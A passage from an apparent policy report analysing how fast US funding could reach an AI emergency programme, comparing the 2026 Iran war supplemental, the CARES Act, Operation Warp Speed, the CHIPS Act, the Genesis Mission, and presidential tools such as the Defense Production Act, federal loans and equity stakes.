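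Suppose Congress voted $100 billion for AI chips and $15 billion for retraining workers, with the same all-or-nothing clause. A president who designated only the chip money would have no legal authority to spend it. Congress could avoid this problem by leaving the clause out, but the president could then choose which parts to spend.

The ruling probably constrains an impatient president less than it seems to. GAO issued it almost 20 months after the message, when the three agencies had already spent money, and GAO can't order an agency to cancel a contract. The emergency designation also mattered less in 2026 than it had shortly before, because the most recent legal spending limits ended with fiscal 2025. A war supplemental no longer needed the designation to avoid automatic cuts, though Congress's own budget rules still treat emergency money more leniently.

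### The $350 billion in the 2027 defence budget

The administration wanted to use Republican votes alone to fund the war, and also to provide the $350 billion of reconciliation money it was counting on in its fiscal 2027 defence budget. Republicans on the appropriations committees disliked the plan from early on. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted such a bill would pass and thought it dangerous to rely on one. In September Deb Fischer, a Republican senator on both the armed services and appropriations committees, warned supporters of Golden Dome not to count on the money, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*.

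Appropriators had their own interest in objecting, because reconciliation lets other committees decide how to spend defence money. Their objection was still reasonable. Missile manufacturers expand their factories when they expect orders every year, and a single large payment doesn't assure them of that.

The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee acted on this in the defence bill it drafted in November, seven weeks into the fiscal year. The bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending and the committee moved into the regular budget. The committee said that important programmes needed "stable, sustainable, and predictable funding". Golden Dome would get $9.4 billion in this way, against a total request of $17 billion. Lawrence (2026),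 in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported the committee's view that reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the programme.

The $69 billion is about a fifth of the $350 billion. It also seems to have brought the Pentagon little extra money overall, because nearly $1.1 trillion is roughly what the administration had first requested in regular funds. The committee freed money for munitions partly by paying for several ships, including submarines, in instalments.

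AI hardware probably fared badly. The summary lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $5 billion for drones and defences against them, in addition to the $9.4 billion for Golden Dome. If all of that money came from the reconciliation request, about $8 billion was left for everything else, enough to cover the $4.2 billion "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" line but not much of the $46 billion "sovereign AI arsenal". The infrastructure line had no existing funding, so a stopgap would normally exclude it too. A programme that most of Washington would call urgent had therefore missed two of the four funding routes, and its chances in the regular bills depended on a committee whose members had other priorities.

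Once it arrives, reconciliation money can carry a programme through a stopgap, as Golden Dome shows. In November the programme's deputy director said the stopgap was not slowing it down, because it was still spending money from the 2025 law (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)). In its list of anomalies, sent within a week of that interview, the White House warned that Golden Dome could not continue production without $5 billion more. Both statements can be true, because work continues under signed contracts while the next batch of production waits for new money. An AI programme funded in the same way could get through one or two stopgaps, but would then need 60 Senate votes to fund its running costs.

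### Whether an AI emergency would go the same way

The 282 days may be a poor guide to how long Congress would take to fund an AI emergency of this size, because much of the evidence suggests that the delay came mainly from opposition to the war. Most Americans disapproved of Trump's Iran strategy. The Senate was almost evenly split over whether the war should continue, and another attempt to limit it failed by 49 votes to 50 on 30 July (Ventura, 2026, *3 Republicans Break Ranks in Attempt to Limit Trump's Iran War Powers*). Democrats were also willing to negotiate over tens of billions for munitions once a ban on offensive operations was included. They objected to what the money would allow the president to do, and seem to have been less concerned about the amount.

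Under the same rules, Congress can approve money much faster when both parties accept that a threat is real and agree on the response, as it did in seven days in September 2001 and with the pandemic laws of 2020. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was controversial, but Congress still passed a supplemental of nearly $80 billion within a month, because the White House sent its request in the first week and most members were willing to fund troops already in combat. In 2026 the administration waited almost four months to ask. An administration that badly wanted AI money could avoid that part of the delay without Congress's help by sending its request sooner.

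It is less clear whether both parties would see AI as a threat. All 12 members of the U.S.-China commission, chosen by leaders of both parties, endorsed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but they didn't have to vote for a particular sum or decide which companies would get it and who would control the result. A member of Congress who is alarmed about AI might want to slow it down, and an alarming event would then make that member less likely to vote for more chips. Democrats in 2026 used the Pentagon's need for money to demand limits on the war, and legislators would probably use a request for compute to seek limits on AI.

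The Pentagon's existing budget also weakened the pressure on Congress to vote. Congress had passed a full year of defence funding on 3 February, 25 days before the war began, and the ships, crews and missiles were already paid for. CSIS's estimate of the extra cost was only 4% to 5% of a yearly budget of around $850 billion. Commanders cut training and flying hours, and in July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that money was running short, but the strikes continued. The Jerusalem Post's *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding against Iran* reported that Trump said in late November that funding for the campaign would last until about the end of January. By then the war would have gone on for about eleven months without a dedicated appropriation.

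A government that wanted $100 billion of chips could not start buying them this way, because it has no stockpile to draw down, and the administration found only $800 million by moving money around for the spy agencies. The effects of inaction would therefore be more visible than they were in the war, which might push legislators to vote sooner. But private firms are already spending about $800 billion a year on building data centres. Legislators who would rather not vote could cite that spending as evidence that the country was already making progress, much as they could see in 2026 that the Pentagon was still fighting.

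A reconciliation bill needs the president's signature, so a party can use one to bypass the opposition only when it holds the White House and both chambers. Neither party will hold all three after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. From then until at least January 2029, a large AI appropriation by any of the four routes will need votes from Democrats and, barring a veto override, the agreement of a Republican president.

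## The CARES Act of 2020 and the CHIPS Act of 2022

Congress has moved much faster than it did over the Iran war. In March 2020 the first Trump administration proposed a pandemic rescue package, and ten days later the president signed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act. Democrats held the House and Republicans the Senate, so neither party could have passed it alone. But Congress has also been very slow to fund technology. It took more than two years to fund the CHIPS Act, a $52.7 billion programme for the semiconductor industry, even though most senators supported it. The Commerce Department then took another two years to make its first final award to a commercial chipmaker.

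### Ten days in March 2020

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin outlined the administration's initial $1 trillion plan to Republican senators on 17 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House seeks $1-trillion economic stimulus, including payouts to Americans* (2020). Two days later Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, introduced the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act. It needed 60 votes to advance and fell short twice, 47 to 47 on 22 March and 49 to 46 the next day, according to the National Law Review's *Coronavirus* (2020). Democrats held out for more money for states and hospitals. They got much of it, and the Senate passed the bill 96 to 0 on 25 March.

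The House approved the CARES Act by voice vote on 27 March 2020, and Trump signed it that afternoon. Taylor, Fram and colleagues (2020) reported in *Trump signs $2.2 trillion stimulus after swift congressional votes* that one Republican had wanted to force a recorded vote, so members sat spaced apart in the visitors' galleries to make up a quorum. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so the Senate had also saved time by taking a bill about health-plan taxes that the House had passed in 2019 and replacing its entire text.

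The CARES Act's time to authority was 67 days counted from the first confirmed US case, on 20 January, or 14 days from Trump's declaration of a national emergency, on 13 March. Two smaller relief laws preceded it, on 6 and 18 March, and a fourth followed on 24 April. The four laws, enacted within seven weeks, added about $2.4 trillion to projected deficits, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus* (2020).

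CBO estimated that the CARES Act alone would add $1.72 trillion to deficits, or about 8% of 2019 GDP. The headline figure of $2.2 trillion, about 10% of GDP, also includes $454 billion to support loans that CBO expected borrowers to repay. Eight percent of 2026 GDP would be about $2.5 trillion, enough for 25 of the hypothetical $100 billion chip purchases.

Much of this speed came from how visible and widespread the harm was. It reached every part of the country in the same few weeks, and members of Congress did not need a classified briefing to understand it. On the day of the Senate vote, McConnell (2020) said in *McConnell on Bipartisan Coronavirus Relief* that officials had advised more than 175 million Americans to stay at home. The next morning the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new claims for unemployment benefit, nearly five times the previous weekly record.

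The benefits were just as widespread. Most adults were due $1,200, and the bill also funded small businesses, hospitals, airports, schools and farmers in practically every district, so members of Congress who opposed it would have been voting against cheques for their own constituents.

Borrowing was also very cheap. The ten-year Treasury yield was below 1% when Trump signed the law, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was buying huge amounts of government debt. Federal debt was about 79% of GDP before the pandemic, compared with 100.6% in 2026. Mnuchin told reporters that Congress could worry about deficits later, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump Wants a $1 Trillion Stimulus*, and very few legislators disagreed.

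### How quickly the money arrived, and who got it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, began paying households 15 days after the CARES Act passed, compared with about ten weeks for a similar programme in 2008. By 5 June it had made nearly 159 million payments worth about $267 billion, three-quarters of them straight into bank accounts whose details it already had from tax refunds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020). The agency had 20% fewer staff than in 2008, and many of them were working from home. Payments were slowest to reach an estimated 12 million people who filed no tax return and received no federal benefits, because the agency didn't know where to find them.

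The mistakes in this programme were small relative to its size. The Government Accountability Office, citing the Treasury's tax inspector, reported that by the end of April the IRS had sent nearly $1.4 billion to people who had died. That was about 0.5% of the total.

Businesses got money even faster, though with much weaker checks. The Paycheck Protection Program offered small firms loans that the government would forgive if they kept paying their staff. Banks made the loans under a system modelled on an existing federal guarantee scheme. Applications opened on 3 April, a week after the signing, and the first $349 billion had run out by 16 April. Congress took eight days to vote more money. Lending resumed on 27 April with another $321 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *COVID Money Tracker*.

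In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) estimated that 23% to 34% of the programme's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers, and each year of employment that the programme preserved cost $169,000 to $258,000. They attributed both the speed and the waste to the lack of an administrative system that could identify which firms were in trouble. Without one, the United States lent so widely that 94% of small businesses eventually got a loan. Other rich countries had better systems and directed more of their aid to firms in distress.

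Unemployment benefits had a similar problem. Congress added a flat $600 a week for each recipient, partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a share of each person's lost wages. Some new claimants had only to declare that they qualified, and criminals took advantage. The Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) puts unemployment fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion. It also cites the Small Business Administration's inspector general, who identified $200 billion of potentially fraudulent lending, $64 billion of it in the Paycheck Protection Program. The $200 billion figure is contested, and the agency itself estimated likely fraud at $36 billion. Even using the agency's estimate, fraud in these programmes cost more than twice as much as the whole CHIPS Act.

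An emergency AI programme would probably lose much less to impostors than the CARES Act did, because it would deal with a few very large companies. Poor targeting is the more relevant risk, because a government in a hurry could easily pay firms for data centres they were going to build anyway. Those would be hard to identify because so much private construction is already under way.

### Treasury money behind Federal Reserve loans

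The $454 billion could have grown more than any other part of the Act. Taylor and colleagues reported that the administration hoped it would support up to $4.5 trillion of lending to businesses, states and cities, more than the federal government spent in a normal year.

The Federal Reserve can create money to lend, but by law it must protect taxpayers from losses on its emergency loans, so it avoids risky borrowers unless somebody else will absorb the losses. Suppose the Treasury puts $10 billion into a new legal entity, the Federal Reserve lends the entity $90 billion, and the entity buys $100 billion of corporate bonds. If defaults cost the entity $6 billion, the Treasury bears the loss and the Federal Reserve is repaid in full. At about ten dollars of lending for each dollar from the Treasury, $454 billion supports roughly $4.5 trillion. The Pentagon hoped for the same ratio from its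 in-house lender in 2026.

CBO counted the $454 billion as costing nothing, because it expected income from the loans to roughly cover the losses. This assumption explains most of the gap between the law's official cost and its headline price, as the American Action Forum's *Why Doesn’t CARES Cost $2 Trillion?* points out. A legislature worried about the deficit may therefore find this kind of support easier to approve than direct spending.

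The Federal Reserve eventually lent only about $40 billion through the programmes this money backed. It had announced on 23 March that it would buy corporate bonds, and investors started lending to large companies again before it bought any. Congress took back $429 billion of unused money that December. The episode shows that a credible promise to lend can work within days, at least when borrowers' main problem is a panic among lenders.

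The Federal Reserve can make emergency loans only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", with the Treasury secretary's approval, to borrowers who can't get adequate credit elsewhere. Its own rules also require at least five eligible borrowers. In 2026, companies building AI data centres could get credit and were borrowing heavily. The Federal Reserve would have difficulty using this power to push healthy companies to build faster, but it could probably use it if credit markets froze and construction stopped.

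### Operation Warp Speed

The CARES Act also provided the first large sum for Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to develop, manufacture and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. This is a closer comparison with an emergency AI programme than household cheques are, because the government was buying technology. The departments announced the partnership on 15 May 2020, seven weeks after Congress passed the Act.

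Officials funded Warp Speed from money that Congress had approved for broader purposes. The CARES Act put $27 billion into a public health emergency fund for vaccines, treatments and medical supplies, including $16 billion for the national stockpile. The Act's wording was broad, the money remained available until September 2024, and the health secretary could transfer some of it between accounts. Officials also drew on a $178 billion fund for healthcare providers. By August 2021 the health department had allocated $14.8 billion of it to developing and buying vaccines and treatments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). Because Congress had given officials so much discretion, they could design a new programme in May 2020 without asking for another vote.

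The health department had the money but lacked experience in buying on this scale, so the Pentagon negotiated many of the contracts. It often used "other transaction agreements", which are contracts exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Novavax's $1.6 billion award, one of the earliest large production deals, was public by 7 July, 102 days after Trump signed the CARES Act and 53 days after Warp Speed began. In the imaginary chip purchase, 61 days pass between the vote and the first large contract. That looks realistic only if officials already know what they want to buy when the money arrives.

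By November the government had ordered 600 million doses from six companies, before any of the vaccines had authorisation. The Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19* (2021) puts the value of these awards, including support for development, at $12.8 billion. The contracts divided the risk in different ways:

| Company | Production award for 100 million doses | When the government paid | If the vaccine failed |
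|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorisation | No payment |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | As the company met milestones | Government could cancel, but had already paid for some work |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | As the company met milestones | Government could cancel and negotiate payment for work done |

Pfizer was rich enough to pay for its own development and factories. In return for carrying that risk, it kept federal officials out of its plants. Moderna was much smaller and needed cash as it went along. The government had already given it $430 million in April for trials and other development work, and its production contract included a bonus of $3 a dose for authorisation by 31 January 2021. The contract also gave the government options on another 400 million doses at $16.50 each, so officials could reserve supply in August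 and decide whether to buy more in December, when they had trial results.

Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, but Sanofi did not start its mid-stage trial until February 2021. The government backed six candidates and accepted that it would waste money on some of them. This made sense because each month of the pandemic cost the economy far more than all six contracts combined.

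Production was harder to speed up than contracting. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. Representatives of one vaccine factory said they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Officials put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. By 27 March 2021, a year after the CARES Act became law, health workers had given about 148 million doses.

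The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, which was less than 0.1% of a year's GDP. A $100 billion purchase of AI chips would be about eight times the 2020 total.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

Several people have called for a similar programme for AI. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, did so in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He wanted the government to set the goal of a system that could compress ten years of AI research into one. It would then set tests, fund some research, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies. He was "certain" that this would achieve the goal within a year. He proposed this instead of a new Manhattan Project, which he thought infeasible because the researchers worked for private companies and the administration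 did not want to run one.

Laye is right that Warp Speed showed a government can work through private firms and still move quickly, but the one-year forecast relies on a misleading comparison. Vaccine companies were finishing a technology that others had worked on for years. The Pentagon's research agency, for instance, had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop the same type of vaccine. In *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, Robertson and Wu (2023) credited the programme's partnerships and command structure, but advised checking that the underlying science was ready before copying it. Levin and Maas similarly warned against starting a Manhattan Project for AI too early. In 2026 the science of AI looks far more ready than it did when they wrote, though nobody can specify the goal as precisely as a regulator can specify a safe and effective vaccine.

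A bigger difference is that advance government orders for AI chips would add little. Without federal orders, most vaccine companies would have waited for trial results before making hundreds of millions of doses, because failure would have left them with worthless stock. The government removed that risk, but AI companies are already taking an equivalent one with their own and borrowed money.

Advance purchases could have a larger effect further up the supply chain, where firms hesitate to expand because they fear the boom will end before a new factory pays for itself. A government could promise to buy, for several years, a share of the output of new chip factories or of the equipment that power stations need. Permits may matter more than money for some of these projects. The Washington think tank IFP (2025) proposed "Special Compute Zones" in which federal agencies would speed up permits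 and help finance new power plants in return for better security at the companies that benefited.

### The CHIPS Act's four years

The CHIPS Act tried to expand that part of the supply chain, and more than four years passed between the first bill and a final award. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced that bill in June 2020. Most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims, and the pandemic had made politicians worry about foreign supply.

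| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2020 | Senators introduce the CHIPS for America Act | – |
| 1 January 2021 | Congress authorises the programme but provides no money | 205 |
| 9 August 2022 | President Biden signs the law with $52.7 billion | 585 |
| 28 February 2023 | The Commerce Department invites applications | 203 |
| 11 December 2023 | It announces the first preliminary terms with a company | 286 |
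| 24 September 2024 | It makes the first final award for a commercial factory | 288 |

Congress accounts for 790 of those days and the Commerce Department for 777.

The authorisation came quickly because its supporters attached it to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. But Congress didn't fund the programme for another 19 months, mostly because of disputes over other policies. The Senate approved $52 billion for chips in June 2021 by 68 votes to 32. The House passed its own version in February 2022, and the two chambers then spent months arguing over the trade, climate and research provisions attached to each. In June 2022 McConnell threatened to block the bill unless Democrats dropped an unrelated spending plan.

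Congress finally passed a narrower bill in late July 2022, with a Senate vote of 64 to 33. Chip shortages had idled car factories in 2021, but no single week was bad enough to force legislators to act. The supporters' main argument was about a possible future war over Taiwan, and it was no more urgent in one month than in the next. Intel postponed a ceremony at its planned Ohio site that summer to pressure Congress.

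Of the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion, $39 billion was for factories and most of the rest was for research. The Commerce Department had no office to hand out money on this scale, so it had to create one, and it competed with banks and chip companies for specialists. Staff spent more than six months writing the rules for applicants. Companies then had to submit detailed financial projections, because the department wanted to pay no more than necessary to get each factory built. It also negotiated with them over profit-sharing, childcare for workers and limits on expansion in China.

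A company that reached agreement got only non-binding preliminary terms, and the department then checked its finances and plans again. Federal money also triggered environmental reviews, even for factories already being built with private funds. Congress exempted many of the projects from these reviews in October 2024, after the first final award.

In that small award, the Department of Commerce promised Polar Semiconductor up to $123 million for a factory in Minnesota. The first large award, up to $6.6 billion for the Taiwanese company TSMC, came on 15 November 2024, 221 days after its preliminary terms and 829 days after Biden signed the CHIPS Act. The department would pay each company as it completed stages of construction, according to NIST, the Commerce agency that ran the programme.

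The pace picked up abruptly after Trump won the election. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that she was trying to allocate all the money before Biden left office, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy. By January the department had finalised more than $30 billion of awards. (Trump's officials later turned most of Intel's award into a government shareholding.) The rush suggests that some of the remaining delay was a choice, but it doesn't prove that the department could have finished two years earlier, because much of the work on these deals was already complete.

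The slow awards probably delayed construction less than the dates imply. TSMC had started building in Arizona in 2021, long before it had a federal contract, and the law included a 25% tax credit that any company with a qualifying factory could claim without negotiating. When Polar got its award, Biden (2024) said in *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Final Award* that his administration had prompted over $400 billion of private investment in semiconductors and electronics. Companies would surely have made some of that investment anyway. Still, a tax credit can influence a company's plans as soon as the law passes, and an AI emergency bill could include one for new data centres or power plants.

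### Which law an AI emergency would resemble

Congress could respond to an AI emergency quickly or slowly, depending on how visible the harm was. If a foreign AI system shut down hospitals and banks across the country, legislators would see the harm in their own districts and might pass a bill within weeks, even if Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. If intelligence officials reported that a rival had trained a better model, the case for funding would be more like the one for the CHIPS Act, because the danger would be serious but hard to see and the money would go to a few companies in a few states. Legislators would have time to attach other demands. I expect the intelligence warning to come first, since an AI lead would probably show up in laboratories before it did visible damage.

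Once lawmakers had approved the money, spending it on an AI programme would be very different from sending payments to households. Under the CARES Act, the IRS could send money to 159 million people because it had their bank details and dollars were not in short supply. A government buying AI chips would depend on a few suppliers with full order books, so doubling the budget might mostly raise the price.

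The time needed to sign contracts would then depend largely on whether the government bought computing capacity or subsidised it. An agency that rented or bought capacity, with broad legal authority and the Pentagon's contracting staff, could plausibly sign its first large deals two to four months after the vote, as Warp Speed did. If Congress instead created a grant programme for data centres or chip factories, with a new office and a separate negotiation for every project, signing would probably take more than two years, judging by the CHIPS Act. Subsidies are slower because officials have to work out what each company would have built without them. A buyer can skip that question, but may pay $100 billion for chips that would have gone into American data centres anyway.

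## The Genesis Mission and what a US president can fund without a new vote

Both of those laws needed a vote in Congress. A president can also start an AI programme alone, as Donald Trump did on 24 November 2025, when he signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. It directs the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and use AI on problems such as fusion power and new materials. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But six of its tasks are "subject to available appropriations", and a general clause applies the same condition to the whole order.

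LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that later steps would therefore depend on Congress. *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (Zhang, 2025), an opinion article, called the mission an "unfunded mandate". The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had funding. According to CAFE, a legal commentary site, Roosevelt's officials hid its $2 billion cost in the War Department's appropriations, with help from a few congressional leaders.

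### Where the Genesis money came from

The Energy Department moved quickly with the money it had. In December 2025, about two weeks after the order, Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, announced the first $320 million for a shared research cloud and groups building scientific AI models, according to FedScoop. A $293 million call for proposals followed in March 2026 and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). In October the department announced another $159 million of awards (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

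If these sums don't overlap, they come to about $770 million in eleven months, some of it for projects lasting several years. That is roughly 0.002% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak.

Congress had already voted most of this money for research. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* traced it mainly to the department's regular appropriations and to funds that the national laboratories may spend on research they choose. The 2025 reconciliation law contributed $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Still, with so little new money, the mission could grow only by taking a larger share of existing budgets.

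In July the White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis from over 15 agencies, but much less than that was new cash. The commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as awards, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). They also seem to include money that Congress had not yet approved. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to contribute over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. Companies and other partners promised a further $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools. Google's share included $40 million of AI tokens and cloud credits.

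The administration did ask for new money, requesting $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run Genesis and support several new supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows the department's planned AI spending rising from $889 million to $1.97 billion. Without the new office, it would have fallen to $769 million.

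The $1.2 billion would have come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The department already had this money and did not want to spend it on its original purposes, but it needed Congress's approval to use it for a new one. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill in April. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that by November both chambers had rejected the request, and a Senate draft capped funding for Genesis work in three offices at about $468 million. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission could not succeed at the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own".

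### Faster and larger tools

Genesis relied on ordinary research budgets. A president who treated AI as an emergency would have other powers, all of which recent administrations have used.

| Tool | Recent use | Sum | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 | $489 million | 12 days from presidential order to contract |
| Emergency military construction | Border wall, 2019 | $3.6 billion | 200 days from declaration to approval of projects |
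| Federal loans | Power plants and grid for Southern Company, 2026 | $26.5 billion | About seven months from the law that widened the programme |
| Equity stake | Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | 11 days from Trump's meeting with Intel's chief executive |
| Foreign investment | First projects under the Japan trade deal, 2026 | $36 billion | 210 days from deal to choice of projects |

### The Defense Production Act

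Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts and is the legal basis for priority orders such as those with a DX rating. The buyer still has to pay, so a $100 billion chip order would need $100 billion in appropriations even if Nvidia had to fill it first.

The buyer can also be a private company. In January 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used the Act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a nearly bankrupt California utility, which paid for the gas itself. A president could similarly move one AI company's chip orders ahead of another's, on the grounds that its work was essential to national defence. That would concentrate compute in a favoured project at almost no cost to the Treasury. The companies whose orders were delayed would probably sue. Seizing chips would need a different law, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition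 property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Under Title III, the government can encourage companies to expand production through purchases, grants, loans and promises to buy. These cost money, and the Act's fund is small. The 2025 reconciliation law added $1 billion, about what private firms spend on American data centres in half a day. Loans under the Act can also fall through. In July 2020 the government announced a $765 million loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients, but put it on hold within two weeks amid questions about trading in Kodak's shares, and Kodak never received it.

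"National defence" is now interpreted very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was using the Act's money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that it was also using the money to raise output at oil refineries. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidise industries they favour. His objection is reasonable, and the same precedents would make it hard to argue that power stations for AI data centres fall outside the Act.

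The Act also needs regular renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill would add five years, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress probably granted another short extension with the September stopgap, since money was still going to energy projects in late October 2026. If an AI emergency came during a lapse, the president would first have to ask Congress to restore most of these powers.

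### Emergency construction

A 1982 law, section 2808 of the code governing the armed forces, lets the defence secretary build military projects that Congress has not authorised. The president must first declare a national emergency that requires the use of the armed forces. The money must come from military construction funds that Congress has appropriated but the Pentagon has not yet committed.

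Trump used this power after Congress gave him $1.375 billion for a wall on the Mexican border instead of the $5.7 billion he wanted. He declared an emergency on 15 February 2019. On 3 September the Pentagon approved $3.6 billion for 11 sections of wall and postponed 127 other projects, including schools and training facilities on military bases. It had already transferred $2.5 billion for the wall. Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

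Courts slowed the work, but Trump was still able to spend on the wall for most of two years while judges considered whether this was legal. A federal judge in Texas blocked the $3.6 billion in December 2019, and an appeals court lifted the block a month later. In October 2020 another appeals court ruled this use of section 2808 unlawful. Joe Biden cancelled the projects in 2021, before the Supreme Court had settled the question.

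A president could fund little compute with the same power. The $3.6 billion was less than two days of current private data-centre investment, and the law covers construction, not chips. It might cover a data centre on a military base if the armed forces needed it for the emergency, but almost certainly not a commercial one.

### How a small appropriation supports large loans

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget shows only a loan's expected lifetime cost to the government, in today's money. Suppose the government lends $100 billion to companies building data centres. Officials expect borrowers to default on $5 billion and the government to recover 60% of that by selling buildings and chips, which leaves a loss of $2 billion. They also expect $1 billion from fees and from charging more interest than the Treasury pays. The recorded cost, or *credit subsidy*, is therefore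 $1 billion, so an appropriation of that amount supports $100 billion of lending.

The Treasury still has to borrow the full $100 billion. Federal debt rises by that amount straight away, even though the recorded deficit rises by only $1 billion.

The 1% figure depends on borrowers defaulting independently, but AI borrowers would probably default together, because they all need demand for computing to keep growing and some are one another's customers. If demand fell, lenders would be selling used chips at the same time, to few buyers. If 30% of the loans defaulted and the government recovered 40% of their value, it would lose $18 billion, or $17 billion after the $1 billion of fees and interest. The loss would add to the deficit, but Congress would not have to vote for the extra $16 billion, because the 1990 law provides permanent authority to cover such increases.

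A careful estimate would include the possibility of a crash from the start. If officials thought a crash had a 10% chance, the expected cost would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 17%, or 2.6% of the amount lent, and $1 billion would support only $38 billion of loans. The lending agency and the White House budget office make these estimates themselves. Because there is no record of federal lending to AI companies, they could defend a wide range of figures, and an administration in a hurry would have a strong incentive to choose a low one.

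The assumed cost of lending can vary widely, as the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital shows. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the office $500 million to support up to $100 billion of lending, which is enough only if the loans cost the government 0.5% of their value. The Pentagon's $20 billion request for fiscal 2027 assumed 10%. At that rate, the earlier $500 million would support just $5 billion of loans, so the office may be able to lend far less than the legal ceiling. The office has also been slow to lend. The Pentagon set it up in December 2022, and it made its first direct loan, $150 million to the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in August 2025.

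The Energy Department's loan office, which the administration renamed the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, is larger and more experienced. The department said in January 2026 that the office had more than $289 billion of lending authority available. The department's *Budget in Brief* lists $5.4 billion of reconciliation money, of which the office got $1 billion for loan costs. That would cover $100 billion of loans if the cost were 1% of the amount lent. In November 2025 the office lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply power to Microsoft.

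The office can finance power plants and transmission lines, but the law behind it does not cover chips. That limit may matter less than it seems in an AI emergency, because electricity is one of the things delaying private projects. The office is probably the only place where a president could quickly commit tens of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure without Congress. Even so, staff have to examine each borrower, and an application from a company new to the office can take more than a year.

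### Equity stakes

On 7 August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past investments in China. The two men met on 11 August. On 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government 433 million shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion.

All of the $8.9 billion was already due to Intel, $5.7 billion of it in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The administration used the money to buy shares in Intel instead, and Intel got the $5.7 billion within a week. The deal sped up the payment, but it also released Intel from most of the construction targets attached to its grants, which gave the government less say over what Intel would build. Lawyers disagreed over whether the CHIPS Act allowed the government to take shares at all, though few people other than Intel's shareholders could sue.

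This method works only where Congress has left money that officials can redirect, as it had for Intel. The money also buys a smaller share of AI companies, because they are so valuable. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, $8.9 billion would have bought less than 2% of the company.

### Japan's $550 billion

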